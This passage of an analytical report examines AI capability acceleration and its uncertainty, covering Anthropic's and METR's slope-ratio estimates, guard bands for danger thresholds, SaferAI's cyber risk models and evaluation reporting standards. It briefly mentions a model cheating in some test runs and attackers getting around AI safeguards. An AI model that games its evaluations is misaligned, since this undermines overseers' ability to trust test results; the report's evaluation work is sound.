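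A reason from outside the data gives better protection against choosing a split just because it fits. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several kinds of curve on four measures, including the ECI and METR's 50% horizon, using data from 2023 onwards. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four. On those three, the curve that predicted best was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. This split follows a known change in how developers train AI models, so the analyst had less freedom to choose where to put it.

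Even so, other upward-bending curves did well on each individual measure, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. Such curves lie close together within the data but diverge quickly beyond it. How far to extend the faster pace also depends on its cause. *METR Time Horizons* expects the pace to drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than the rest of the budget.

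### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic faced the problem of short windows in April 2026, when it asked whether Claude Mythos Preview marked an acceleration. It fitted two straight lines to its AI models' scores on the AECI, its internal capability index, one for scores before a chosen breakpoint and one for scores after it. It then divided the second slope by the first, so a ratio of 1 would mean the pace had not changed.

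It tried three breakpoints, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. These are the two extremes:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Moving the breakpoint from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 hardly changes the slope before it, which comes from several years of data, but more than doubles the slope after it. Only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the later slope is essentially the difference between two scores divided by a sixth of a year. If each score had an independent error of 2 points, that slope would have a standard error of 17 points a year, which is larger than the entire earlier slope. Measured from Opus 4.5, over four and a half months, the same errors would give a standard error of about 8 points a year. The lower ratio of later to earlier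 slope, which uses the Opus 4.5 breakpoint, is therefore better supported, but it still depends heavily on a single AI model. The AECI's published error bars don't help here because they are probably too narrow.

Anthropic also recalculated the ratio for earlier dates, each time using only the data available at that date. This check is sensible because if the method had often shown an acceleration that disappeared once later scores were added, a high ratio in April 2026 would be weak evidence of a real one.

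With only one AI model after the breakpoint, a one-time jump followed by growth at the old pace looks the same as the start of faster growth, and no choice of breakpoint can solve this problem. For example, Mythos Preview might have scored high because Anthropic trained a larger model than usual, which would raise scores once without changing how fast they grow afterwards.

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, gave some support to the idea of a jump. The line through Anthropic's eight frontier AI models up to Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year. When Anthropic extended that line, Opus 4.7 lay about 1.0 point above it, within the error bars, and Mythos Preview lay about 5.8 points above it. At that rate, Opus 4.7 was less than a month ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview was about five months ahead.

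Opus 4.7 had no effect on the slope ratio, because the ratio uses only AI models that advance the frontier and Mythos Preview had already scored higher. Leaving Opus 4.7 out is defensible if the question is how fast the best AI models improve, but it also leaves out a result that fitted the old trend. Still, Opus 4.7 is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview's help with research speeds up later work, because it came out only nine days after Mythos Preview and could hardly have benefited much from that help.

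### METR's investigation at Anthropic

More data points beyond the break arrived in the autumn. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. Zvi recounts that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased AI models, figures on training compute, headcount and spending on agents, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 staff members. The Indian Express (2026) reports that three of these models finished training between July and October.

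The assessment contains statements of very different kinds, with different amounts of support:

| Statement | Kind | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's released and unreleased AI models | Derived from measured benchmark scores | Error bars of the index |
| Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Ratio of fitted slopes | 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast | Judgement from all the evidence | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
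| About 80% of the acceleration comes from AI | Causal attribution | Very uncertain, no interval |

#### The fitted ratio

The ratio of 1.9 is based on a full year of scores since the breakpoint, so it is much better supported than Anthropic's April ratios. It also depends on which AI models are included in the fit. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included newer AI models that Anthropic had not yet released.

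A slope ratio well above 1 does not by itself rule out a single jump. Suppose the old pace of 13.6 points a year had continued through the year to October 2026, except for one jump of 5.8 points halfway through. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores over that year would have a slope of

13.6 + 1.5 × 5.8 = 22.3 points a year,

which is 1.6 times the old pace and inside METR's interval. The scores after the jump can separate the two explanations. After a jump they would run parallel to the old line, 5.8 points above it, whereas under a faster pace the gap would keep widening. Zvi grants that someone who looks only at the public AI models can still argue for a step at Mythos Preview and an unchanged rate otherwise. With the unreleased ones added, he finds, that account no longer fits. This is the best evidence in the report for a lasting change of pace, and it comes from a handful of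 AI models that outsiders cannot test.

The interval also affects forecasts that extend the faster line. If the old pace was 13.6 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 implies a gain of 26 points over the next year, and the interval gives a range of 20 to 38. These figures assume the pace does not change again. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but added that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work and that it was not confident in its conclusion.

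#### The wider judgement

METR's staff also gave an overall judgement comparing the pace in October 2026 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Their central figure, about twice as fast, agrees with the fitted ratio. Their range appropriately extends lower, to 1.3 instead of 1.5, because the judgement has to cover errors that the fit does not account for. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreement within the team, and the range is not a formal 95% interval.

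METR listed reasons its estimate of the acceleration could be too high or too low, according to the German version of its summary in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The estimate may be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify, or because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, and because the AECI has at times grown more slowly than real-world effects.

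The ratio depends heavily on the slow early pace in its denominator. If Anthropic's normal pace was a quarter higher than the pace METR measured before October 2025, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.5, and no one could detect the mistake by collecting more new scores.

#### The attribution to AI

Explaining why the pace rose is much harder than measuring the increase. METR would need to know how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI assistance, which can't be observed. Its staff had to rule out other causes and weigh indirect evidence.

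They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace, but only weakly support that explanation. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, employees estimated they were around 12 times as productive with the best internal AI model as they would be without AI. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

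The 80% figure is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72. Without AI's added contribution, the pace would have been 1.18, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 / 1.18) as it would otherwise have been.

If the 80% is treated as exact, applying the same calculation to the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 gives a speed-up from AI of 1.4 to 2.1. If the share was 50%, the central value drops from 1.6 to 1.3. The calculation leaves out whatever help AI gave before October 2025, because that help is part of the old pace. An estimate of AI's total effect on research would have to add it.

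### The case against an acceleration caused by AI

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but attributes much of the gain to catching up with the frontier. A company behind its rivals can improve quickly by adopting what others have already shown to work, and its pace should fall once it is in front. METR itself cautions that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which is consistent with this explanation. Naam's argument is a good objection to treating the ratio as a fact about AI progress in general. It explains the latest scores less convincingly, because they come from AI models at or beyond the public frontier.

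Combining data from several companies can also produce an acceleration that none of them experienced. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. A chart of record capability scores can bend upwards in the same way when a faster-improving company overtakes a slower one. METR's ratio avoids this effect because it follows a single company.

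Naam also objects that benchmark scores do not measure research. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of tasks that agents completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. These data weaken the inference from faster-rising scores to faster research. They do not contradict a faster rise in Anthropic's scores, because they come from a different company, where researchers choose which tasks to delegate.

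The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano challenge the 80% most directly. Naam reports their finding that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, which leaves open how much AI contributed. METR's confidence about training compute addresses only part of this challenge, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments, and each of these could raise the pace while training compute grows as before. AI use also rose over the same months, so we can't separate the causes by timing alone.

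Most of the evidence that might separate them is secret. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR published its conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative and turned down a small number of its requests for data. METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also said that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

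Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. He was more cautious about the size of AI's contribution than METR, which gave a figure of 80%, writing that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research.

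## Comparing an uncertain estimate with a danger threshold

Developers' safety policies call for measures such as stricter safeguards or a restricted release when an AI model reaches a capability threshold. A developer that has only an estimate of a model's capability can say at most that the model is probably below the threshold, and readers need to know how likely that is.

The invented prediction from earlier was a 50% time horizon of 4 hours for a new AI model. Suppose a policy requires further safeguards at 10 hours. On the logarithmic scale, this threshold is ln(10/4) = 0.916 above the estimate. Dividing that distance by the standard error gives a z-score, and the probability above that score in the standard normal distribution is the chance that the true horizon exceeds the threshold.

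| Errors included | Standard error | Distance to the limit, in standard errors | Chance of exceeding 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score only | 0.153 | 6.0 | about 1 in a billion |
| All four sources | 0.549 | 1.67 | 5% |

An evaluator who carries forward only the error in the score would treat the verdict as certain. The 5% chance is itself somewhat low. Using Student's t distribution, which suits a line fitted to nine AI models, raises it to 7%. If the evaluator instead corrects the slope for regression dilution, the estimate becomes 4.8 hours and the chance about 10%.

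### Guard bands

Manufacturers and regulators face the same problem whenever they use an imperfect instrument to check a product against a limit. The JCGM, the committee responsible for the GUM, published a guide to such decisions in 2012. The simplest rule compares the measured value with the limit and ignores measurement error. Under this rule, a product measured just inside the limit passes, even though it has nearly a 50% chance of being outside it.

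A stricter rule, guarded acceptance, moves the pass mark inside the limit by a margin called a guard band:

highest acceptable estimate = limit − r × 2 × standard error.

A common choice is r = 1, which keeps the chance that an accepted product is over the limit at or below 2.3%. The table applies the rule to the 10-hour threshold and does the subtraction on a log scale.

| Largest permitted chance of being over the limit | Guard band, in standard errors | Highest acceptable estimate, all errors | Highest acceptable estimate, score error only |
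|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 5% | 1.64 | 4.1 hours | 7.8 hours |
| 2.3% | 2 | 3.3 hours | 7.4 hours |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 1.8 hours | 6.2 hours |

The 4-hour estimate passes narrowly at 5% and fails at 2.3%.

Which row to use depends on how bad each mistake would be. If missing a dangerous AI model is k times as bad as adding safeguards to a harmless one, the developer minimises the expected loss by accepting a model only when its chance of being over the limit is below 1/(1 + k). This cutoff is 5% when k is 19 and 0.1% when k is 999. The JCGM treats the choice as a business or policy decision that cannot be made from statistics.

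Accepting fewer faulty items means rejecting more good ones. In one of the guide's examples, a machine makes resistors of which 10% are out of tolerance. With a small guard band, inspection accepts 1 faulty resistor and rejects 7 good ones out of every 100 inspected.

A guard band can also be placed beyond the limit. If police use a radar with a 2% standard error and want to be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded a 100 km/h limit, they should issue tickets only for readings of at least 107 km/h. A developer follows the same rule if it adds safeguards only on clear evidence that an AI model has crossed a threshold. At the 5% level, the estimate in the earlier example would have to reach about 25 hours before the developer added safeguards. Under this rule, a developer benefits from measuring imprecisely, because a larger standard error raises the estimate required to trigger safeguards. Guarded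 acceptance gives the developer an incentive to measure precisely, which is a strong reason to prefer it when the developer does its own testing.

Developers' policies also include safety margins, but often for reasons other than measurement uncertainty. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set its safety buffer at six times the effective training compute, compared with the fourfold growth it allowed between tests. The buffer guarded against progress between tests and did not widen when a test was imprecise.

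By April 2026 Anthropic was using other margins. It set its threshold for automated AI research early, so that the threshold would trigger before a feedback loop produced extreme acceleration. It had also relied on "rule-out" tasks, which were so easy that an AI model that failed them could not plausibly speed up research dramatically. Such tasks act as a wide guard band and need no standard error, but they are informative only while AI models fail them. Claude Mythos Preview passed them. On one task it made a piece of code run 399 times faster, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of human work.

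The JCGM's method assumes that the evaluator has already corrected for all known significant systematic effects. A guard band of two standard errors does not protect against an error that the standard error leaves out, such as fitting a curve of the wrong shape.

### Anthropic's judgement of April 2026

Under its policy, Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos Preview could dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. For one of its arguments, technical staff estimated how many times as productive they were with the model as without AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about 4. Anthropic combined this with an elasticity, the percentage by which progress speeds up when researchers' output rises by 1%, and got a multiplier on overall progress "below 2×".

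The passage gives no interval, no value for the elasticity and no equation. It does add that doubling the pace this way would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one observed. If the elasticity is constant, then

multiplier = uplift^elasticity,

and 40^elasticity = 2 implies an elasticity of about 0.19. The multiplier for an uplift of 4 is then about 1.3. This is a reconstruction, and Anthropic may have used a different equation.

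| Elasticity | Uplift of 2 | Uplift of 4 | Uplift of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.35 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.50 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The elasticity matters most. If it is 0.19, the staff would have to be underestimating their uplift tenfold for the multiplier to reach 2, whereas if the uplift is 4, the elasticity needs to be only 2.7 times higher. The elasticity is probably also harder to estimate than the uplift, because it depends on how much a shortage of computing power limits researchers when they have more ideas to test.

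An evaluator could attach a probability to the verdict by making two Type B judgements, one about the survey result and one about the elasticity. Suppose the survey result is right to within a factor of 2, as a 95% range. The chance that the multiplier exceeds 2 is then about 1% if the elasticity is also right to within a factor of 2, and about 5% if it is right only to within a factor of 3. Anthropic's conclusion looks reasonable on these assumptions, but the published passage doesn't show which of them Anthropic would accept.

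Anthropic based the decision mainly on its own daily use of the model, not on the calculation. In that use, the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic described this as a "qualitative judgment" by its Responsible Scaling Officer and admitted that the basis was hard to show to outsiders. It also argued that people had made the advances behind the model without significant help from AI. It was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

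Some of the supporting evidence was one-sided. In a survey of 18 staff members, one thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would lower these numbers, as they had for the previous model, but did not hold any. It did follow up on early claims that the model had made major research contributions, and found the contributions smaller than first thought or different in kind. As Anthropic acknowledges, checking only the positive claims introduces a selection bias, since nobody looked for contributions that staff had underrated.

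Anthropic first checks whether growth in its capability scores has accelerated, because if it hasn't, AI cannot have caused an acceleration. By April, this check could no longer rule out acceleration caused by AI, and the acceleration reported in the later system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 did not rule it out either. The verdict therefore depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. In the autumn, employees guessed that their productivity had risen 12-fold. With an elasticity of 0.19, that gives a multiplier of 1.6, which is closer to 2 but still below it.

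### From benchmark scores to expected harm

A capability threshold is a stand-in for harm. Another option is to estimate the harm itself and set a limit on that, as nuclear regulators do with accident risks. The research organisation SaferAI has tried this for cyberattacks. It began with a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), then set out the general procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) then presents nine risk models, each for one type of attacker, target and method.

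The most thoroughly tested of the nine concerns criminal groups of about ten people who break into firms with 75 to 250 employees, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom of around $100,000. Its structure is a product:

expected yearly damage = number of groups × attacks per group × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities that each step works, given that the previous step worked. Baseline values come from crime statistics and case studies in which AI played little part.

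Two benchmarks measure AI capability, Cybench, with 40 hacking-contest problems, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model able to solve a given benchmark task. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering five tasks for each of ten factors, then discussed them with the others and revised them. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence in that range. A Monte Carlo simulation then turned these estimates into a distribution of yearly damage.

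Each draw takes all its values from the same expert, which preserves the tendency of a pessimistic expert to be pessimistic about every value. Drawing each value from a different expert would lose this correlation and could greatly understate the uncertainty. If ten factors are each uncertain by a factor of 2, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 9 when the errors are independent, but by a factor of 1,024 when they all go in the same direction.

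The resulting distribution of damage estimates was so skewed that its mean was higher than its upper quartile. If the distribution were log-normal, its 95% range would extend at least a factor of 14 above and below the median. The published error bars cover only the middle half of the distribution, so a reader used to 95% intervals would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

Murray and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the estimated increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases. The other eight risk models rely only on these simulated experts.

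The AI models of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine. Expected damage fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had. In a skewed distribution, narrowing the range lowers the average even if the typical value stays the same. For a log-normal distribution, halving the spread from the level just described would cut the average roughly in half. An expert's overconfidence therefore biases the estimate of expected damage as well as narrowing the interval around it.

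Murray and colleagues fixed the AI model's level at a particular task, so error in the benchmark scores does not enter their published results. They also calculated the risk from a hypothetical AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Half a year later, Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench problems that Anthropic gave it, in all ten attempts. The risk model cannot distinguish between AI models that can solve even the hardest tasks.

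### Intervals too wide to use

One objection to propagating every error is that the developer ends up with a range from harmless to catastrophic and has to base its decision on something else, as Anthropic did. This is a good objection to relying on the risk models' dollar figures. Murray and colleagues themselves advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and recommend using the models to compare risks and to locate disagreements between experts.

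The case for omitting errors is weaker when an estimate is compared with a single threshold, because a wide interval still has a definite meaning there. In the 10-hour example, a guard band of two standard errors lowers the pass mark to 3.3 hours. If time horizons double every 110 days, AI models reach that mark about 174 days before they reach 10 hours, so the developer needs extra safeguards that much earlier. A developer may find this too burdensome, but omitting errors from the calculation would only hide the risk.

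A threshold decision also needs only one end of the interval. For a 10-hour limit, the test is whether the upper end is below 10 hours, and it makes no difference whether the horizon might be as short as 1.4 hours. But the upper end can depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, as it does for METR's longest time horizons, so a developer could pass or fail by choosing a different equation. A policy that relies on the upper end should specify in advance how to calculate it.

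Better measurements can narrow the interval if the developer chooses the right ones. Even unlimited runs of the benchmark would lower the 5% chance in the example only to 4%. Measuring the time horizon of one more AI model, about as capable as the new one, would lower it to 1.4% if the prediction stayed at 4 hours, because the result would reduce the uncertainty in the slope of the line. Testing the new AI model itself on long tasks would be better still. The JCGM recommends weighing the cost of reducing uncertainty against the benefit of knowing more. A measurement that could not change the decision isn't worth paying for to inform that decision. Some inputs, such as the elasticity of AI progress, may stay uncertain however much the developer spends.

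A developer can also add the safeguards before determining whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological and chemical weapons, but it applied real-time filters and access controls anyway. With the safeguards in place, the overall risk depends much less on exactly where the threshold is.

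This is the most practical reply where such safeguards exist and cost little compared with the harm. But it replaces one uncertain quantity with another, the chance that somebody gets past the safeguards. Murray and colleagues left that chance out of their risk models, in effect setting it to 100%, because recent reports showed that determined attackers could get around the protections on leading AI models.

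## How a report should separate measured from extrapolated claims

Developers usually tell the public whether a model has crossed a danger threshold in a sentence or two of a summary, beside benchmark scores and success counts that look equally certain. Readers can distinguish the extrapolated conclusion from the measured results only if evaluators mark which is which. Under most current standards, evaluators should report error bars, but no standard appears to require them to label extrapolated values.

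### What the standards ask for

NIST AI 800-2 is voluntary draft guidance on automatically scored benchmark tests. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. No final version seems to have appeared since.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's three practices for reporting results. Practice 3.1 covers statistical analysis, and ExecutiveGov reports that NIST recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. NIST names two sources of variation, the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of items, and warns that an analysis may leave out others, such as the prompt format. Under Practice 3.2, evaluators share the details of the test and consider publishing results for each item as well as averages. In Practice 3.3,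 NIST asks for "qualified claims" and wants evaluators to avoid overgeneralizing, which makes this practice the closest of the three to a rule on extrapolation.

The Princeton researchers want Practice 3.3 to go further. They tested 14 AI models, with five runs per task, and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only slightly. They propose that evaluators state whether a claim concerns work that a person checks or work that runs unattended. An accuracy of 90% may be enough for an assistant but far too low for an unattended agent, and readers can't tell from an interval around the 90% which use the evaluator meant.

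The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, finished its first guidance in July 2026 (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), calls for evaluators to report standard errors, confidence intervals or their Bayesian equivalent. It does not cover how to interpret results, so it has no rule for extrapolated claims. Evaluators should, however, define in advance what they are measuring, which limits the claims they can make later.

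Under the network's rules, evaluators who tune prompts or settings should report results only on items they did not use for tuning, typically 20% to 30% of the benchmark. If they keep 50 items of a 200-item benchmark for the final test, the standard error of a 60% score doubles from 3.5 to 6.9 points. A report should therefore give the number of items behind the score as well as the size of the benchmark.

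For chemical and biological risks, McCaslin and colleagues proposed a more detailed checklist of 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). Developers who follow it report their scores with the number of items and runs and a measure of uncertainty. They also state which results would have overturned their conclusion, so readers can see how close the scores came to doing so.

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity (results carry over to conditions outside the test) and reproducibility. Under the chapter, signatories also estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and they justify the estimate by giving its assumptions and uncertainties.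 Their safety margins must account for uncertainty in the risk assessment, for example by considering the past accuracy of similar assessments. These provisions do not require signatories to mark individual numbers as extrapolated.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft that extends its guidance beyond benchmarks to uplift studies, open for comment from 24 November 2026 until 22 February. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) Uplift is the help that an AI system gives a person beyond what they could do without it. Evaluators often infer it from benchmark scores instead of measuring it. For example, Scale AI worked with NIST on DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or harmful purposes. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's research lead said the team wanted to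 study how much uplift a novice could get. The best AI models reached roughly 67% accuracy. With one run per question, that score has a 95% interval of about 63% to 71%, but the interval covers only the accuracy of the answers. Any claim about how much those answers would help a novice in a laboratory is extrapolated until somebody tests it with novices.

### What published reports do

Many evaluations still omit uncertainty. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. Developers' safety reports have had less scrutiny. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. Each report gave useful details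 that the others lacked, but all three provided too little information about sample questions and test conditions. Three reports are too few to estimate how often developers give uncertainty intervals.

Developers' reports generally document test scores better than the conclusions they draw from them. In system cards of early 2025, OpenAI gave 95% bootstrap intervals for many of its risk tests and explained that it had calculated them by resampling attempts while keeping the problems fixed. This method gives an interval for benchmark accuracy. OpenAI warned that such intervals leave out differences between problems and can be too narrow for small problem sets. It also called its results a lower bound on what the AI model might do with more effort, but gave no interval for this judgement about untested conditions.

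In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but concluded that it had not reached the dangerous capability level. Reporting the two separately is useful because evaluators can observe whether test results cross an alert threshold, but they must judge how the model would perform in attacks outside the test to decide whether it has reached the capability level.

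In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic states that all results come from the final snapshot of the model with its safeguards on, unless a passage notes otherwise, so a reader can tell which system a score describes. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected the labels on derived values in its section on capability trends so that readers would not confuse its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index with the public one.

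Anthropic states its conclusions about risk in words, without numbers. It called the catastrophic risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It expected the risk from novel ones to remain low, "with substantial uncertainty", even if it released the AI model to everyone. That release never took place, so no test could have measured the risk. Anthropic warns readers that this second conclusion is uncertain, but one reader may take "low" to mean 1% and another 1 in 10,000.

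METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives three time-horizon estimates, two of them with intervals. METR states the scoring rule behind each estimate and declines to endorse any of them. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities. METR states this basis in the sentence before the conclusion, so readers can see that the conclusion does not come from METR's own measurements. The evidence is the weak point, because the report gives neither those scores nor the number of runs in which the model cheated.

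METR also discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, and that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. Such a disclosure matters more for a judgement, like METR's verdict, than for a count, because outsiders could check a count against the logs if they had them.

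### What each kind of claim needs

The table uses the invented AI model from the earlier examples, which scored 60% on 200 items with five runs of each. Its predicted time horizon was 4 hours. Suppose it also failed all ten attempts at a simulated network attack.

| Claim | What must accompany it | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Observed count | Numerator, denominator, set-up, scoring rule and exclusions | "The agent finished the simulated attack in 0 of 10 attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. We excluded none." |
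| Rate on the same items | Number of items and runs; an interval for variation between runs | "On these 200 problems we expect 60% (95% interval 58% to 62%, covering variation between runs)." |
| Rate on similar items | How the evaluator chose the items; an interval that includes this choice | "On problems written to the same specification we expect 60% (95% interval 55% to 65%, covering the choice of problems and runs)." |
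| Fitted capability | Version of the index, benchmarks, equation; an interval and the errors it includes | "Its score on version 3 of our index, from 14 benchmarks, is 152 (90% interval 149 to 155, covering noise in the scores but not the choice of benchmarks)." |
| Unmeasured result | The word "predict", the range of the data, an interval with its errors, alternative fits, past accuracy | "From nine weaker AI models we predict a horizon of 4 hours (95% range 1.1 to 14, covering errors in the score and the fitted line). A corrected slope gives 4.8 hours. Such ranges contained 8 of 9 hidden results." |
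| Forecast | Last date in the data, assumed rate, an interval with its errors, rates from other periods, past accuracy | "Our data end in March. If horizons keep doubling every 131 days, they reach 40 hours in 14 months (7 to 22, covering error in the current horizon). Rates from other periods give 10 to 21 months. Last year's forecast was a third too low." |
| Threshold claim | The threshold, the quantity that stands for the danger, the chance of exceeding it, the chance the policy permits, any other evidence | "We put the chance that the horizon exceeds 10 hours at 7%. Our policy permits 5%, so we treat the threshold as crossed." |

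The further a claim is from the benchmark runs, the more a report must say about it. A count needs enough detail for someone else to repeat or check it. A derived estimate needs the same detail about its inputs, plus an interval and a list of the errors the interval includes. The list is essential because the interval depends on which errors are included, as the table's two intervals for the same 60% show.

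A report should also name each score precisely, because several tests may share one label, such as "MATH", and a benchmark may have subsets of very different difficulty. The meaning of a score also depends on how the evaluator combines attempts. An AI model that solves an item in one of five attempts gets 20% for it if the evaluator averages the attempts and 100% if the evaluator counts only the best one.

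A report should give the range of the data behind an extrapolated estimate, as in "from nine weaker AI models," so that readers can see how far the estimate goes beyond that range. The evaluator should choose alternative fits that a critic would accept as reasonable, and should do so before seeing the estimates they produce. Otherwise it's easy to print two that agree with the preferred fit.

Few evaluators have a record of past accuracy, and those without one should say so. They often have the data to compile one. When METR moved to its larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 AI models and found that the new values generally lay within the old intervals. A forecaster would learn more from the exact number of the 14 that did. METR had earlier estimates for 33 models but left 19 out of the comparison, some because their developers had withdrawn them and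 others because they were far behind the frontier. A published record should disclose such omissions, because accuracy on the remaining models may differ from accuracy on all of them.

The sentence that reports a capability estimate can't hold every assumption behind it. Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card, a form on which evaluators document and justify those assumptions. A report could put the card in an appendix and keep the sentence to the estimate, its interval and the main errors the interval doesn't cover.

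### A paragraph rewritten

Suppose that a developer's summary describes the invented AI model, here called Heron, like this:

> Heron solves 60% of coding problems and can work alone for four hours. It cannot carry out a network attack. We expect its successors to handle a full working week within 14 months. Heron remains well below our 10-hour threshold.

All four sentences sound like test results. Here is a version that separates the kinds of claim:

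> *Observed.* Heron passed 600 of 1,000 runs on our 200 coding problems (five runs each). It finished the simulated network attack in 0 of 10 attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. We excluded no runs. *Estimated.* On problems written to the same specification, we expect Heron to pass 60% of runs (95% interval 55% to 65%, covering the choice of problems and runs but not grading errors). Its success rate on the simulated attack is probably below 26% (95% upper limit). *Extrapolated.* We did not test Heron on long tasks. Using results from nine weaker AI models, we predict that Heron has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours (95% range 1.1 to 14 hours), or 4.8 hours if we correct for noise in their scores. When we hid each of the nine results in turn and predicted it, our range contained the hidden result eight times. If horizons keep doubling every 131 days, they will reach 40 hours about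 14 months after Heron. Uncertainty in Heron's horizon widens this to between 7 and 22 months, and doubling times from other periods give 10 or 21 months. We put the chance that Heron's horizon exceeds our 10-hour threshold at 7%, or 12% with the noise correction. Our policy permits at most 5%, so we are adding the safeguards.

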